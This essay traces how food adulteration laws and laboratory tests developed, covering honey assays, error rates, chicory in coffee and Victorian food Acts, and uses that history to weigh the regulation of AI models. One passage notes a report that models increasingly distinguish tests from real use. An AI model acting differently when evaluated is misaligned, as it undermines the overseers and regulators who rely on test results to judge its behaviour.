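# Food Adulteration Tests and the Law, and What They Imply for Regulating AI

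## What a rule needs from a test

Food adulteration is the sale of food that someone has secretly diluted, substituted, coloured or contaminated. Laws against it in Britain, the United States and Europe go back more than two centuries. Enforcement has relied heavily on chemistry, because shoppers usually cannot see or taste the fraud and courts need evidence. A legislature can forbid an adulterant that no laboratory can yet detect, but whether it should is an old dispute in food law. Governments now face the same dispute over artificial intelligence, because they are writing rules about how AI models may behave while researchers are still working out how to test for that behaviour.

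### The terms, with honey as the main example

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Economically Motivated Adulteration (Food Fraud)*, gives the example of a manufacturer that adds cheap vegetable oil to expensive olive oil and sells the mixture as pure olive oil. Nobody knows how common such fraud is, because the people who commit it try to avoid detection. The FDA cites outside estimates that put the cost at about $10 billion to $40 billion a year.

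An assay is a laboratory procedure that shows whether a substance is present, or how much of it there is. A well-established assay for honey tests for added syrup. Bees gather nectar from plants in a group called C3, while maize and sugar cane belong to another group, C4. The European Commission explains that the two groups take up carbon's two stable isotopes in different proportions. An analyst measures the proportion in the whole honey and in protein extracted from it. Adding corn syrup changes the proportion in the honey but not in the protein, so a difference of more than one part per thousand suggests that somebody has added syrup.

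The detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that an assay can reliably find. *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 7% for the honey isotope assay, so a jar with 5% corn syrup will usually pass. A jar with added beet sugar will usually pass too, because beet is a C3 plant, like the flowers the bees visit.

A false positive is a test result that marks a genuine food as adulterated. In *Modified sugar adulteration test applied to New Zealand honey*, Frew, McComb and colleagues (2013) took honey directly from hives to be sure it was authentic, yet 37% of the manuka honey failed the isotope assay. One cause is that pollen is extracted from the honey along with the protein and distorts the protein's reading. The honeys most at risk are also among the most valuable. Grainger (2022), in *C4 sugar adulteration methodology*, notes that failures are frequent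 in manuka honey rich in methylglyoxal, the compound buyers value it for.

Analysts judge a suspect sample against a reference range, the spread of values found in genuine samples. The range's reliability depends on which samples were used to build it. According to Walker and colleagues, an Australian government review raised the concern that laboratories were judging Australian honey against "typical" ranges that may not suit it, because they were built mainly from European and Asian honey.

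An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates capability evaluations, which measure performance on set tasks, from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. In an automated evaluation, software gives the model a set of questions and grades the answers, often with the help of another language model.

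### Six requirements

A regulator needs six things to enforce a rule against a product. No statute sets out all six, so this working list draws on food law and forensic practice.

1. A definition of the offence
2. A test with known error rates
3. A reference range for the genuine article
4. Lawful access to samples
5. An arbiter for disputed results
6. A test that still works when sellers know it

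Defining a food in law can be surprisingly hard. The *Food Safety Act 1990*, Britain's main food statute, makes it an offence to sell food "not of the nature, substance or quality demanded by the purchaser", in the wording of Isle of Anglesey County Council's *Food sampling by authorised officers*. Somebody has to decide what that phrase means for each food. European law defines honey as a substance that bees leave in the comb to ripen, but some producers harvest it early and remove the water in a factory. Whether the result counts as honey depends on the legal definition, which no instrument can supply. Walker and colleagues report that experts at a European meeting in 2018 agreed that legislation did not properly define immature honey.

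Error rates matter because a court has to know how far to trust the analyst. The second part of *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022) quotes the guidance that English prosecutors follow on novel techniques. It lists four factors: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate (or the existence of standards for it), and whether the field generally accepts it. An ingenious technique can still fail on the error rate if nobody has run it on enough samples whose true nature they already knew.

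The reference range can be hard to establish, as it has been for honey. Most of the 131 studies of honey authenticity in a 1998 review had fewer than 30 samples. Commercial databases for nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that compares a sample's whole chemical profile with stored profiles, now hold more than 20,000 honeys, but they are private. The Government Chemist, Britain's official referee on food analysis, held a seminar on the technique in 2019. Some attendees thought it was not yet suitable for enforcement because there was too little information about the databases.

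Access depends mostly on legal powers. Section 29 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* lets an authorised officer, without the seller's consent, buy a sample of any food, take a sample of any food that appears intended for sale, and take anything that could serve as evidence from premises the officer may enter.

In Britain, when the seller's chemist and the authority's chemist disagree, the Government Chemist acts as the referee. The authority's chemist is the public analyst, whom a local authority appoints to test food for enforcement. Officers must divide an official sample into three parts: one for the authority to test, one for the owner, and one to hold in reserve. If the results conflict, the Government Chemist tests the reserve. The Government Chemist's *Submit a second expert opinion sample* describes a typical re-test, for a mould toxin in nuts, which takes about 20 working days. Analysts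 measure the disputed sample three times on each of three days, alongside blank material, both plain and with a known amount of the toxin added. The owner usually pays £1,500 plus tax, and public money covers most of the rest.

That leaves the seller who has read up on the test. People change the way they commit fraud in response to the available detection techniques, as the FDA observes, and a honey packer who understands the isotope assay can simply buy beet syrup instead of corn syrup. A 2026 review, *Honey Fraud as a Moving Analytical Target*, refers to "system-aware adulteration strategies". The difficulty is that a fair trial pulls the other way. A defendant needs the method and the data in order to rebut them, and Walker and colleagues regard disclosure as mandatory, yet a published method is also a guide to evading it. Their compromise is confidential release to an independent body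 able to judge the data, such as the Government Chemist. (Some of them work at the laboratory in question, though it is hard to think of a better candidate.)

AI evaluations are weak on several of these points. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers design such systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure, and that the same input can produce different outputs. There is some progress on error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method for stating the uncertainty in a model's score and illustrated it on 22 models. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

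A reference range is harder to set for AI than for food. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing models with a baseline such as human performance, so that a reader can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. This helps with capabilities, but it doesn't provide a model that everyone agrees is genuine, comparable to honey taken straight from the hive.

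A model trained on a test's questions may score higher than its abilities warrant, so the network advises keeping questions or answers private. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (PYMNTS) reports that NIST launched a programme in 2026 that tests models on data withheld from them. Keeping tests secret from developers may not be enough, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns.

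### Why a court minds false positives more than a survey does

Suppose public analysts test 1,000 samples of honey, each from a different seller, and 100 of the samples are adulterated. Their test detects 90% of the adulterated samples and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adulterated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

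The analysts accuse 135 sellers, and 45 of them, a third, are innocent, even though the test flags only 5% of genuine jars. The share of flagged jars that are genuine also depends on how common adulteration is. If only 10 of the 1,000 samples were adulterated instead of 100, the same test would give 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, and more than five in six of the accused would be innocent.

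Lawyers call confusing these two figures the prosecutor's fallacy. Walker and colleagues borrow the illustration that every cow has four legs, but not every four-legged animal is a cow. Legislation can confuse them too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808* (2021), which governs tests for drug residues in animal products, defines "alpha error" as the probability that a sample is compliant although it tested non-compliant. Read literally, that is the 33%. The regulation then caps alpha error at 1% for banned substances and 5% for others. But a laboratory can guarantee such a figure only for the share of compliant samples that it wrongly flags, because it does not know in advance how many samples are bad. If that share were 1%, the example would give 9 false alarms and 90 true ones, so one accused seller in eleven would be innocent.

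Forensic scientists get round the confusion with a likelihood ratio. They divide the probability of the result if the sample is adulterated by its probability if the sample is genuine:

0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

Before the test, the odds that a given sample was adulterated were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives 2 to 1, which matches the two-thirds in the table. A ratio of 18 is only moderate support for the accusation on the European forensic scale that Walker and colleagues reproduce, where "moderate" covers 10 to 100 and "strong support" begins above 1,000. Walker and colleagues think the expert should report only the ratio and leave the rest of the reasoning to the court, which has all the other evidence.

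The same arithmetic shows how large a reference set has to be. Suppose a chemical marker is present in every syrup used to adulterate honey, and analysts find it in none of 1,000 genuine honeys. Walker and colleagues put the likelihood ratio at about 1,100. If 10 of the 1,000 contained the marker, the ratio would drop to about 100. The higher figure is probably too high, because finding no marker in 1,000 honeys is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 among genuine honeys, which would lower the ratio to about 330.

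Now compare a market survey with a prosecution. A survey wants to know how much of the honey on sale is adulterated. The raw result, 13.5%, is too high, but anyone who knows the error rates can correct it:

(13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 0.10, or 10%

Correcting the count by subtracting 45 from 135 gives the true number of guilty sellers, apart from sampling error, but it doesn't identify any of them, and a court has to judge one particular seller. British food law is largely criminal law, so the prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and a one-in-three chance that the seller is innocent leaves a great deal of doubt. In practice, officials rely much more on administrative tools such as improvement notices than on prosecution.

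Further testing can help when the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a second such test had the same error rates as the first, 81 of the guilty and only about 2 of the innocent would fail both. But manuka honey that fails the isotope assay because of its pollen will very likely fail it again, and the repeat will make a false accusation look better supported than it is.

### Three views on whether rules should wait

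People who have thought about this problem fall roughly into three camps.

- Test first: legislators should not forbid an adulterant until a laboratory can prove its presence, a position for which chicory in coffee is the standard British example.
- Rule first: legislators should forbid a harmful practice once they recognise it, because the ban creates the posts, budgets and pressure from which a test will come.
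- Inspect something else: regulators should check what they can already see, such as premises, records and supply chains, and should not rest the case on an analysis of the product.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between testing first and making rules first in AI regulation an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

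The camps disagree partly about what has historically determined when laws are passed. If food statutes usually followed soon after a new test, that would be some evidence that legislators need a test before they can act. If they followed scandals, elections and lobbying, whether or not a test was ready, then waiting for a test looks more like a choice.

Rules also differ over whether a number can replace proof. A presumptive limit is a legal figure below which food is presumed adulterated unless the seller proves otherwise. It makes the prosecutor's job easier, but genuine food with unusual chemistry can be presumed adulterated. For example, European law generally requires honey to score at least 8 on a scale of enzyme activity, which falls as honey ages or gets warm. Walker and colleagues cite a survey of some 20,000 beekeepers' honeys in which more than 92% scored above 8. A prosecutor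 who treated a low score as proof of adulteration could therefore wrongly accuse up to 8% of those beekeepers.

A ban on any trace of a substance becomes stricter as detection limits fall, even if nobody amends it, because analysts find traces that their predecessors missed. Those who want a test before a rule therefore have to say how good the test must be, while those who want the rule first have to say whether the legislature meant to ban quantities it could not have imagined.

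The camps disagree most about whether tests keep working once sellers know about them. If most tests do, waiting for one leads to years of reliable enforcement. If sellers get round each test soon after it appears, waiting achieves little, and the case for inspecting records and premises is stronger. British policy on honey already relies partly on records. The Food Standards Agency says that when a business or an official queries a test result, the government recommends weighing it alongside other evidence, including records that trace the honey from beehive to jar. Sellers can forge records too, so inspecting them does not entirely avoid the problem.

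## The view that a rule needs a test first

People who want a test before a rule think a ban does harm when violations can't be proved. Honest sellers obey it and lose customers to dishonest ones, while officials must either prosecute on weak evidence or leave the law unused. Their best example is nineteenth-century Britain, where Parliament had banned the sale of coffee mixed with chicory, a much cheaper root that looks similar to coffee when roasted and ground. From 1840 the government declined to enforce the ban, and in 1850 a minister told the House of Commons that no test could show with certainty whether a mixture contained chicory.

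### The ban and the Treasury minute

An Act of 1803 set a penalty of £100, and forfeiture of the goods, for adulterating coffee. An 1822 Act let dealers sell coffee substitutes under the substitutes' own names but penalised selling them as coffee. As an MP explained in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, an 1827 Act allowed only the Commissioners of Excise or Customs to order prosecutions under these laws, and the Commissioners took their orders from the Treasury. A cheated customer or an undercut grocer therefore could not bring a case, and ministers could suspend the law by letter.

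In 1832 the Treasury warned sellers that after two months' notice they must "abide the consequences" of selling mixtures, and Excise officers brought prosecutions. In August 1840 it reversed itself, telling the Excise to drop pending cases and let dealers mix chicory with coffee. It gave three reasons, none of which concerned tests: the Treasury lords believed that Parliament had meant to allow the mixture, they saw no loss of revenue as long as duty was paid on the chicory, and they wanted the government to interfere as little as possible between seller and buyer.

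Sir Francis Baring, who had issued the minute as Chancellor of the Exchequer, gave a better argument for it in the Commons in 1851. According to Hansard, he said respectable traders had told him that the law punished honest dealers and protected dishonest ones, because dealers who refused to mix lost trade to neighbours who mixed. They also told him that the Excise could not stop the practice even if it used all its powers.

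Lifting the ban did not protect honest dealers, though. A group of grocers told another MP, Thomas Baring, that they had kept selling pure coffee for years after 1840 and had started mixing only when less scrupulous neighbours forced them to.

On 23 May 1850, the MP Chisholm Anstey asked the Commons to direct the Excise to prosecute. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Wood, by then Chancellor, replied that he had asked the Commissioners of Inland Revenue whether there was any "ready, certain, and available test", and they had answered that there was none, "neither by chemical nor by any other mode". Without one, he said, prosecutors would have to suborn shop assistants to give evidence against their employers. Anstey called out that chicory was easy to tell from whole coffee. This was true, but it didn't help with coffee that a grocer had already ground. Anstey did not press his motion to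 a vote.

The chemists had a hard time detecting chicory in coffee. Roasting turns both partly to charcoal, and both turn water brown. Coffee contains caffeine and chicory does not, but finding caffeine in a canister proves only that there is some coffee in it.

### What Hassall saw

Ten weeks after Wood's statement, on 2 August 1850, the London physician Arthur Hill Hassall read a paper to the Botanical Society of London in which he identified chicory in ground coffee with a microscope. Clayton (1908), in *Arthur Hill Hassall, Physician & Sanitary Reformer*, says that Wood's statement provoked him into it. Hassall gives a plainer account in *Food Adulterations* (1855), where he says that he had recently moved to London and noticed that something was wrong with the ground coffee.

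His method relied on plant anatomy. Coffee is a seed and chicory is a root, and roasting chars their tissues without destroying the structure. At 140 times magnification, a fragment of coffee shows angular cells that stick together so firmly that they break before they separate. Chicory cells are mostly longer, separate easily and contain none of coffee's aromatic oil. Chicory also has bundles of dotted vessels, which coffee lacks, so an analyst who sees them in a powder sold as coffee knows that somebody has added a root.

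Hassall also described a cruder test that anyone could try at home. Ground chicory turns cold water deep brown almost at once, whereas coffee colours it slowly and faintly. He warned that a quick brown stain was only grounds for suspicion, because dealers also darkened their coffee with burnt sugar, which has the same effect. The home test could therefore be used for screening, and he had a better test to confirm the result.

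He examined 34 coffees and found chicory in 31 of them. Twelve also contained roasted corn. "Delicious Family Coffee" was three-quarters chicory, and "Fine Plantation Ceylon" was nearly all chicory. These proportions are rough because he judged them by eye. But the law penalised any mixture sold as coffee, so a prosecutor needed only to show that it contained chicory.

Within a fortnight of the paper, Thomas Wakley, an MP and the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, had agreed with Hassall that the journal would pay for a series of reports on all kinds of food. The first appeared in January 1851 and the series ran until the end of 1854. Wakley insisted on printing the name and address of every shop, whether its goods were pure or not, and took the legal risk himself. Adulterators had three months' grace before the naming began. Clayton credits Hassall personally with more than 2,300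 of the nearly 2,500 analyses.

Hassall had no error rate of the kind a modern court would ask for. The closest substitute is the response of the dealers he accused, who had good reason to expose any mistake. A reviewer whom Clayton quotes knew of only one or two who had tried to defend themselves, and none who had succeeded. That is decent evidence for the method, though a grocer in 1851 would have had trouble finding another microscopist to contradict Hassall.

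### From the microscope to the label

Policy did not change quickly once Hassall had supplied a test, which suggests that the lack of one was not the real obstacle. In 1851 Thomas Baring moved that the Treasury revoke the 1840 orders. Wood now admitted that it was possible "by a minute process" to detect chicory in coffee, but he said it was still exceedingly difficult to produce adequate proof. The Commons rejected the motion by 94 votes to 89. When Baring tried again later that year, he lost by 199 to 122. The government's majority had grown from 5 to 77, even though *The Lancet* had published instructions for the test.

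A change of government in February 1852 did more. It made Benjamin Disraeli, who had voted with Baring both times, Chancellor. That May the chairman of the Board of Inland Revenue, John Wood, wrote to the botanist John Lindley asking for help, in letters the Royal Horticultural Society now holds. The first findings were ready within a month. *Two reports on the adulteration of coffee*, by Lindley and Hooker and dated June and November 1852, gave the revenue its own coloured plates showing the microscopic structure of the substances. A catalogue entry for the chairman's file, *Copy correspondence between John Wood* and various parties, lists the substances covered: chicory, four other roots from mangel-wurzel to carrot, and the seeds of beans, peas, lupins, acorns and malt.

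The chemists also tried again in December 1852, when Graham, Stenhouse and Campbell's *Chemical report on the mode of detecting vegetable substances mixed with coffee* dealt with 24 possible adulterants. Their best-known method was to measure the density of an infusion. Chicory releases much more soluble matter into water than coffee does, so an infusion of a mixture is denser than one of pure coffee. This complemented the microscope, which is good at detecting a root but poor at measuring how much of it there is.

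In July 1852 the Treasury banned the mixture again without waiting for the chemists, and gave grocers three months to clear their stock. The ban took effect on 3 November, and the government fell in December without having prosecuted anybody under it.

The next Chancellor was William Gladstone, who had voted with Baring in the first division of 1851. In February 1853, Hansard reports, he announced that grocers could sell the mixture after all if the packet was labelled "Mixture of chicory and coffee". The label did not have to give the proportions. An MP asked whether dealers in pepper would have the same privilege, and Gladstone said certainly not, because rice in pepper was an adulteration and chicory in coffee was not. In March, according to Hansard, he confirmed that the revenue would prosecute anyone who sold the mixture without a label, and that a label would not protect a seller who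 had added anything else.

This was close to what moderates had wanted. *Justice to Chicory*, available on Dickens Journals Online, appeared in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words* in the weeks when the 1852 ban was taking effect. The article accepted mixing chicory with coffee as long as sellers did not hide it.

Shortly after the new rule came in, Hassall tested it by buying from 34 shops, asking for coffee each time. He went back to the same shops a few days later.

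| What he was sold when he asked for coffee | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coffee | 3 | 9 |
| Chicory mixture, labelled | 21 | 23 |
| Chicory mixture, not labelled | 10 | 2 |

Unlabelled mixtures, the only ones still illegal, fell from ten to two. Hassall credited his own first report and the £100 fine, but complained that shops were still passing off the mixture as widely as ever. Even on his second visit, he got a chicory mixture about three times in four when he asked for coffee. The test could enforce Gladstone's rule, but that rule covered labels and did not require grocers to sell customers what they asked for.

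### Tobacco, and who pays for a test

Wood had other reasons for leaving coffee alone, and most of them did not depend on what a microscope could show. He thought chicory harmless and believed that cheap mixtures increased the sale of coffee. He relied on the maxim *caveat emptor*, let the buyer beware, and said that no coffee drinker had complained to him and that anyone who wanted pure coffee could buy the beans and grind them. Above all, he dreaded sending officers into every coffee seller's shop. By his count 131,000 grocers held licences to sell coffee, and one MP guessed that 95 in every 100 sellers mixed it. Farmers also had an interest by 1851. Most chicory had been imported and taxed in 1840, but growers in Lincolnshire, Essex and Yorkshire were now raising it untaxed and writing to the Chancellor to protect their market.

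That last change undercut one of the Treasury's reasons for the minute. In 1840 the Treasury had seen no fraud on the revenue as long as chicory paid duty. Home-grown chicory paid no duty, but the minute stayed in force.

Tobacco was different. Wood told the Commons that the government interfered there purely for revenue and that he did not take "the slightest care" of the smoker's health. Anstey read out the number of prosecutions for adulterating tobacco with chicory, sugar and other substances: 78 in 1844, 102 in 1845, 15 in 1846, 9 in 1847, 15 in 1848 and 12 in 1849. He thought the fall showed that the prosecutions had worked. Prosecutions would also have fallen if officers had lost interest, but tobacco revenue kept rising, which fits his explanation better.

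Two of the cases the Excise brought in 1847 concerned tobacco that contained chicory, 5% in one and 3% in the other. Three years later, the revenue commissioners told Wood that nobody could be sure of finding chicory in coffee, where it often made up half the packet. The officials need not have been dishonest, since a roasted root may well be easier to find in tobacco leaf than in ground coffee, which is also roasted. But they had been given a reason to look for it in tobacco. In 1842 the Excise had set up a laboratory, the forerunner of today's Government Chemist, to detect adulterated tobacco.

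Hassall's table of duties for 1853 lists revenue of about £4.75 million from tobacco and about £463,000 from coffee. The duty was a little over three shillings a pound on tobacco and threepence on coffee, so a pound of chicory sold as tobacco cost the Treasury at least twelve times as much as a pound sold as coffee.

The coffee test was probably missing mainly because the government had not paid anyone to look for one. Wood had asked whether a test existed, but had not asked anyone to develop one. Equipment was not the obstacle, since Hassall's book recommends a microscope suitable for food work at six guineas. The idea also had precedents. Clayton names three writers who had used microscopes to identify starches in the 1840s. When the revenue consulted a botanist in 1852, it had a report within a month, although Hassall had by then published what to look for. The laboratory eventually adopted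 the method, and in 1861 one of its assistants drew the microscope views reproduced in Connor's *Coffee and Chicory* as an aid to detection.

Courts had also sometimes managed without a laboratory test. A *Household Words* article on Dickens Journals Online mentions grocers whose convictions for adulterating coffee with ground peas were reported in 1818. Witnesses, seized stock and informers can all prove a mixture. Early coffee law made this easier, because until 1832 dealers could not even keep chicory on the premises.

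A test can also exist for decades without leading to a law. In 1820 Friedrich Accum, a German chemist working in London, published *A Treatise on Adulterations of Food and Culinary Poisons*. The book caused an outcry and included simple tests that a careful reader could carry out. One used ammonia, which turns blue if copper is present, to detect the copper that picklers used to keep vegetables green. More than thirty years later Hassall used the same reaction on sixteen jars of pickles from London shops and found copper in every one. Clayton writes that the efforts of Accum and the writers who followed him "led to no practical result". Parliament did not pass its first general Act against adulteration until 1860.

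The chicory case therefore supports a weaker claim than people usually draw from it. A test makes a ban cheaper to enforce and fairer to honest sellers, and it deprives ministers of one excuse for not acting, but having a test did not determine when the British government acted.

### The same argument about AI

Hardly anyone who works on AI evaluation thinks the tests are good enough. People disagree about what lawmakers should do until the tests improve, and critics of today's tests ask for less delay than their opponents sometimes assume.

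Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, are the most pessimistic. They point out that a crash test is useful to a regulator because engineers understand why cars fail. A car that protects its driver at one speed will also do so at lower speeds, so a single result covers many cases that nobody has tried. Modern AI models learn statistical patterns from data, and no comparable theory lets a regulator infer from a good score how a model will behave outside the test. They therefore think American and European rule-makers are wrong to assume that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can show that a model is safe. They still want the law to require human oversight where the stakes are high, and better warnings about risk where the stakes are lower.

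If Hassall's coffee sample contained chicory, the rest of the canister almost certainly did too, and its contents would not change before the customer got it home. An AI evaluation samples a model's answers to some questions to predict its answers to others, often in different circumstances. That prediction is less reliable, so the complaint that the test is too immature is stronger for AI than it was for coffee.

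Weidinger and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that fixed benchmarks often fail to measure what matters in real use, and add that one-off audits are too laborious to apply widely. They propose developing evaluation the way aviation and medicine developed safety testing, with measures that relate to performance in use, regular revision as evidence comes in, and permanent institutions to maintain them. On this view, the tests are poor because the field is young and has few such institutions, which is roughly what was wrong with food analysis in 1850.

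In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should produce evidence as well as be informed by it. They propose incentives for developers to evaluate models before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Several of these proposals would need new rules, but none depends on having a finished test for dangerous behaviour. In the coffee story, their position is closer to that of the chairman of the Inland Revenue, who wrote to a botanist in 1852, than to that of the Chancellor, who reported in 1850 that no test existed. Casper and colleagues still worry that a demand for evidence can become a reason to put off regulation.

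There is still a good argument against attaching penalties to weak evaluations, the same one the coffee traders put to Sir Francis Baring. Suppose a law fined any developer whose model failed an unreliable test for dangerous behaviour. A company that tested thoroughly and published the results would record more failures than one that tested as little as the law allowed. The fines would fall on the more careful company, and its competitors would learn to test less thoroughly. A duty to run evaluations and report the results has less of this effect, because a company can comply whatever the results are.

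The weakness of this argument is that people can keep making it however good the tests become. In 1850 Wood said there was no certain test for chicory. In 1851 he accepted that it could be detected, but said the difficulty was adequate proof. Those who think AI evaluation is too immature to support legal duties could avoid his position by saying now which behaviour a test must detect, what rates of false alarms and missed cases they would accept, and who should do the measuring. They could also say who should pay for the work. Hassall found the coffee test on his own initiative, but he needed a medical journal's money to turn it into a four-year survey of the food trade.

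## The view that passing the rule brings the test

People who want the rule first think a ban creates demand for tests, because the authorities who enforce it have to hire chemists, who need methods they can defend in court. Their main example is again Britain, where Parliament passed general Acts against adulteration in 1860, 1872 and 1875, after Hassall's survey ended in 1854. By the time of the third Act, nearly two-thirds of counties had an analyst, but in the meantime magistrates had convicted shopkeepers on analyses that no chemist could have justified.

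### The Acts of 1860 and 1872

The *Lancet* reports caused such an outcry that the Commons set up a Select Committee, which sat in 1855 and 1856. According to *Sophistication detected*, a history of milk adulteration (Atkins, 1991), the evidence the committee heard confirmed Hassall's findings. Parliament debated five bills before passing a weak compromise in 1860.

The 1860 Act set a maximum penalty of £5 for knowingly selling food that contained something injurious to health, and for selling as pure any food that was "adulterated or not pure". It also dealt with the appointment of analysts, who needed medical, chemical and microscopical knowledge. The Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster, quoted the clause that year as saying that local authorities "shall" appoint analysts, but described it as a power, and in practice nobody forced authorities to appoint them. Officials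 could not take samples, so a customer who suspected a grocer had to buy the goods and take them to the analyst, if the district had one. Atkins counts seven appointments in the United Kingdom in twelve years, and few of those analysts did much.

The 1872 Act raised the penalties, pressed authorities harder to appoint analysts and let officers collect samples. The Spectator's 1874 article *The Prevention of Food Adulteration* argued that sampling by officers was the important change, because the earlier laws had relied on consumers, who were often ignorant or apathetic.

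Some authorities moved quickly after the Act passed in August 1872. Clerkenwell, a London parish, took it up that October, according to its Medical Officer of Health. Clerkenwell and two neighbouring boards each agreed to offer £100 a year, hoping the combined sum would attract a distinguished chemist. By March 1873 they had hired Theophilus Redwood, professor of chemistry to the Pharmaceutical Society. Clerkenwell also made one of its sanitary inspectors responsible for collecting samples.

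Rural areas did much less. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in 1875 that the Act was practically a dead letter in those areas. The inspectors were usually police superintendents, who could not leave their other duties to carry samples to an analyst.

The 1872 Act still did not define adulteration, so analysts applied different definitions. Chinese producers often coated green tea with Prussian blue or clay to improve its colour. British customs officers had passed such tea for years, but The Spectator reported that analysts were now condemning it. Sir Henry Peek, who had spent thirty years in the tea trade, told the Commons that the High Sheriff of Anglesey had paid a large fine for selling the finest green tea available. Jeremiah Colman, the mustard manufacturer, pointed out that the government made mustard and cocoa for the Navy as mixtures, while grocers paid fines for selling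 similar mixtures. Both men had a commercial interest, though Colman could cite the Navy's published reports. Another MP mentioned analysts who had given contradictory opinions on the same article.

Traders complained in such numbers that the government asked for a new Select Committee, which the Commons appointed in April 1874. According to The Spectator's summary that July, the committee concluded that adulteration had fallen greatly and that dealers now cheated their customers rather than poisoning them. It also concluded that most of the complaints arose because authorities lacked the money to hire competent analysts, and that accused traders often had good reason to say the analyst did not understand the work. In a passage that Atkins quotes, the committee found that the Act had done "some serious injury and injustice to the milksellers". The committee was appointed because traders protested,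 and it heard a great deal from them, so it may have overstated how common the injustice was.

### What the 1875 Act changed

George Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge of the next bill, told the Commons that an experienced draftsman had tried to define "adulteration" and failed. Clare Read, who had sat on the committee, said he had collected about 40 definitions and had never seen such a jumble. The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act, 1875* therefore avoided the word in its main offence. Section 6, as published in the Irish Statute Book, banned selling "to the prejudice of the purchaser" food that was not of the "nature, substance, and quality" demanded, with a maximum penalty of £20.

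This let a court start from what the customer had asked for. If somebody asked for coffee and received coffee with chicory, the court did not have to decide whether chicory was an adulterant. A label saying the product was mixed still protected the seller if the added ingredient was harmless and the seller had not used it to increase the bulk fraudulently or hide poor quality.

The original bill punished only people who "knowingly" sold bad food, and it made an exception for the "usage of trade". Lyon Playfair, a chemist and MP, objected that it had once been the usage of trade to put 25% water in milk. He also thought that a seller could escape punishment by not knowing his own business. Neither phrase remained in section 6. Atkins thinks the food trade's biggest defeat was that prosecutors no longer had to prove fraudulent intent.

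The rest of the Act set out how to get from a shop counter to a conviction:

1. An officer bought the food. A shopkeeper who refused to sell it faced a penalty of up to £10.
2. The officer told the seller that the sample was for analysis and offered to divide it into three sealed parts, as officers still do.
3. The analyst, who could not have an interest in the local food trade, issued a certificate. The officer could send the sample by post, which dealt with the problem of the overworked police superintendents.
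4. The certificate was sufficient evidence in court unless the defendant asked to have the analyst called as a witness.
5. If either side asked, the magistrates could send a sample to the Inland Revenue's chemists at Somerset House for a second analysis.

Measured against the six requirements for enforcing a rule, the three Acts compare as follows.

| Requirement | 1860 | 1872 | 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|
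| Definition of the offence | "Adulterated or not pure" | Adulteration still undefined | Food other than what the buyer demanded |
| Test with known error rates | Tests for some foods, error rates unknown | The same, with nothing reliable for foreign fat in butter | The same, but with a new butter test |
| Reference range | None in law | None in law | None in law; analysts set their own |
| Access to samples | Through customers | Through officers | Through officers, with a penalty for refusal |
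| Arbiter | No official laboratory | No official laboratory | Somerset House |
| Test that works when sellers know it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Parliament could create an offence, a right to take samples and a referee by law, but it could not create an accurate test or knowledge of what genuine butter contained that way. If the rule-first view is right, the test and the knowledge had to come from the people the Acts put to work.

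Parliament needed several attempts even at the parts it could supply. Courts in England and Scotland gave conflicting decisions on section 6. The *Sale of Food and Drugs Act Amendment Act 1879*, in the Irish Statute Book, stopped sellers from pleading that the buyer had wanted the food only for analysis, a defence that would have been useful against almost every official sample. A later *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London, City of* praised the 1875 offence as easy to enforce in clear cases, but said it left courts guessing how much preservative a buyer could be presumed to have accepted. Detailed regulations on preservatives came in 1925, about forty years after preservatives had come into general use.

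### The analysts organise

On 7 August 1874, about three weeks after the press reported the committee's low opinion of some analysts, 25 analysts met in London with Redwood in the chair and founded the Society of Public Analysts. Campbell, a public analyst writing in *Chemistry World* for the Society's 150th anniversary, says that one of its first tasks was to write the definitions of adulteration that the 1872 Act lacked. Analysts needed figures as well as wording, because they knew little about the chemistry of genuine food. Atkins reports that the Society set a minimum of 80% fat for butter. It also set limits for milk, which soon brought its members into conflict with Somerset House.

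These definitions had no legal force of their own, and the analysts who wrote them would also apply them as expert witnesses. Peek accused the analysts of making too much of tiny quantities of foreign matter in order to look clever. Still, a shopkeeper was better off with one published standard than with a different private one in each town.

The Society first published its papers in *Chemical News*. After a disagreement with the editor, it started its own journal, *The Analyst*, in March 1876. Members compared methods in print, and the argument over butter shows how useful this was.

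### The butter test

In 1874 Otto Hehner and Arthur Angell, the public analysts for the Isle of Wight and for Hampshire, published a way to detect other animal fats in butter. Earlier analysts had relied mainly on physical properties such as the melting point, but a manufacturer could blend cheap fats until they melted at the same temperature as butter. The microscope was less useful for butter than it had been for coffee. It could show crystals, which meant that some of the fat had been melted, but Devon farmers scalded their cream, which could produce crystals in good butter.

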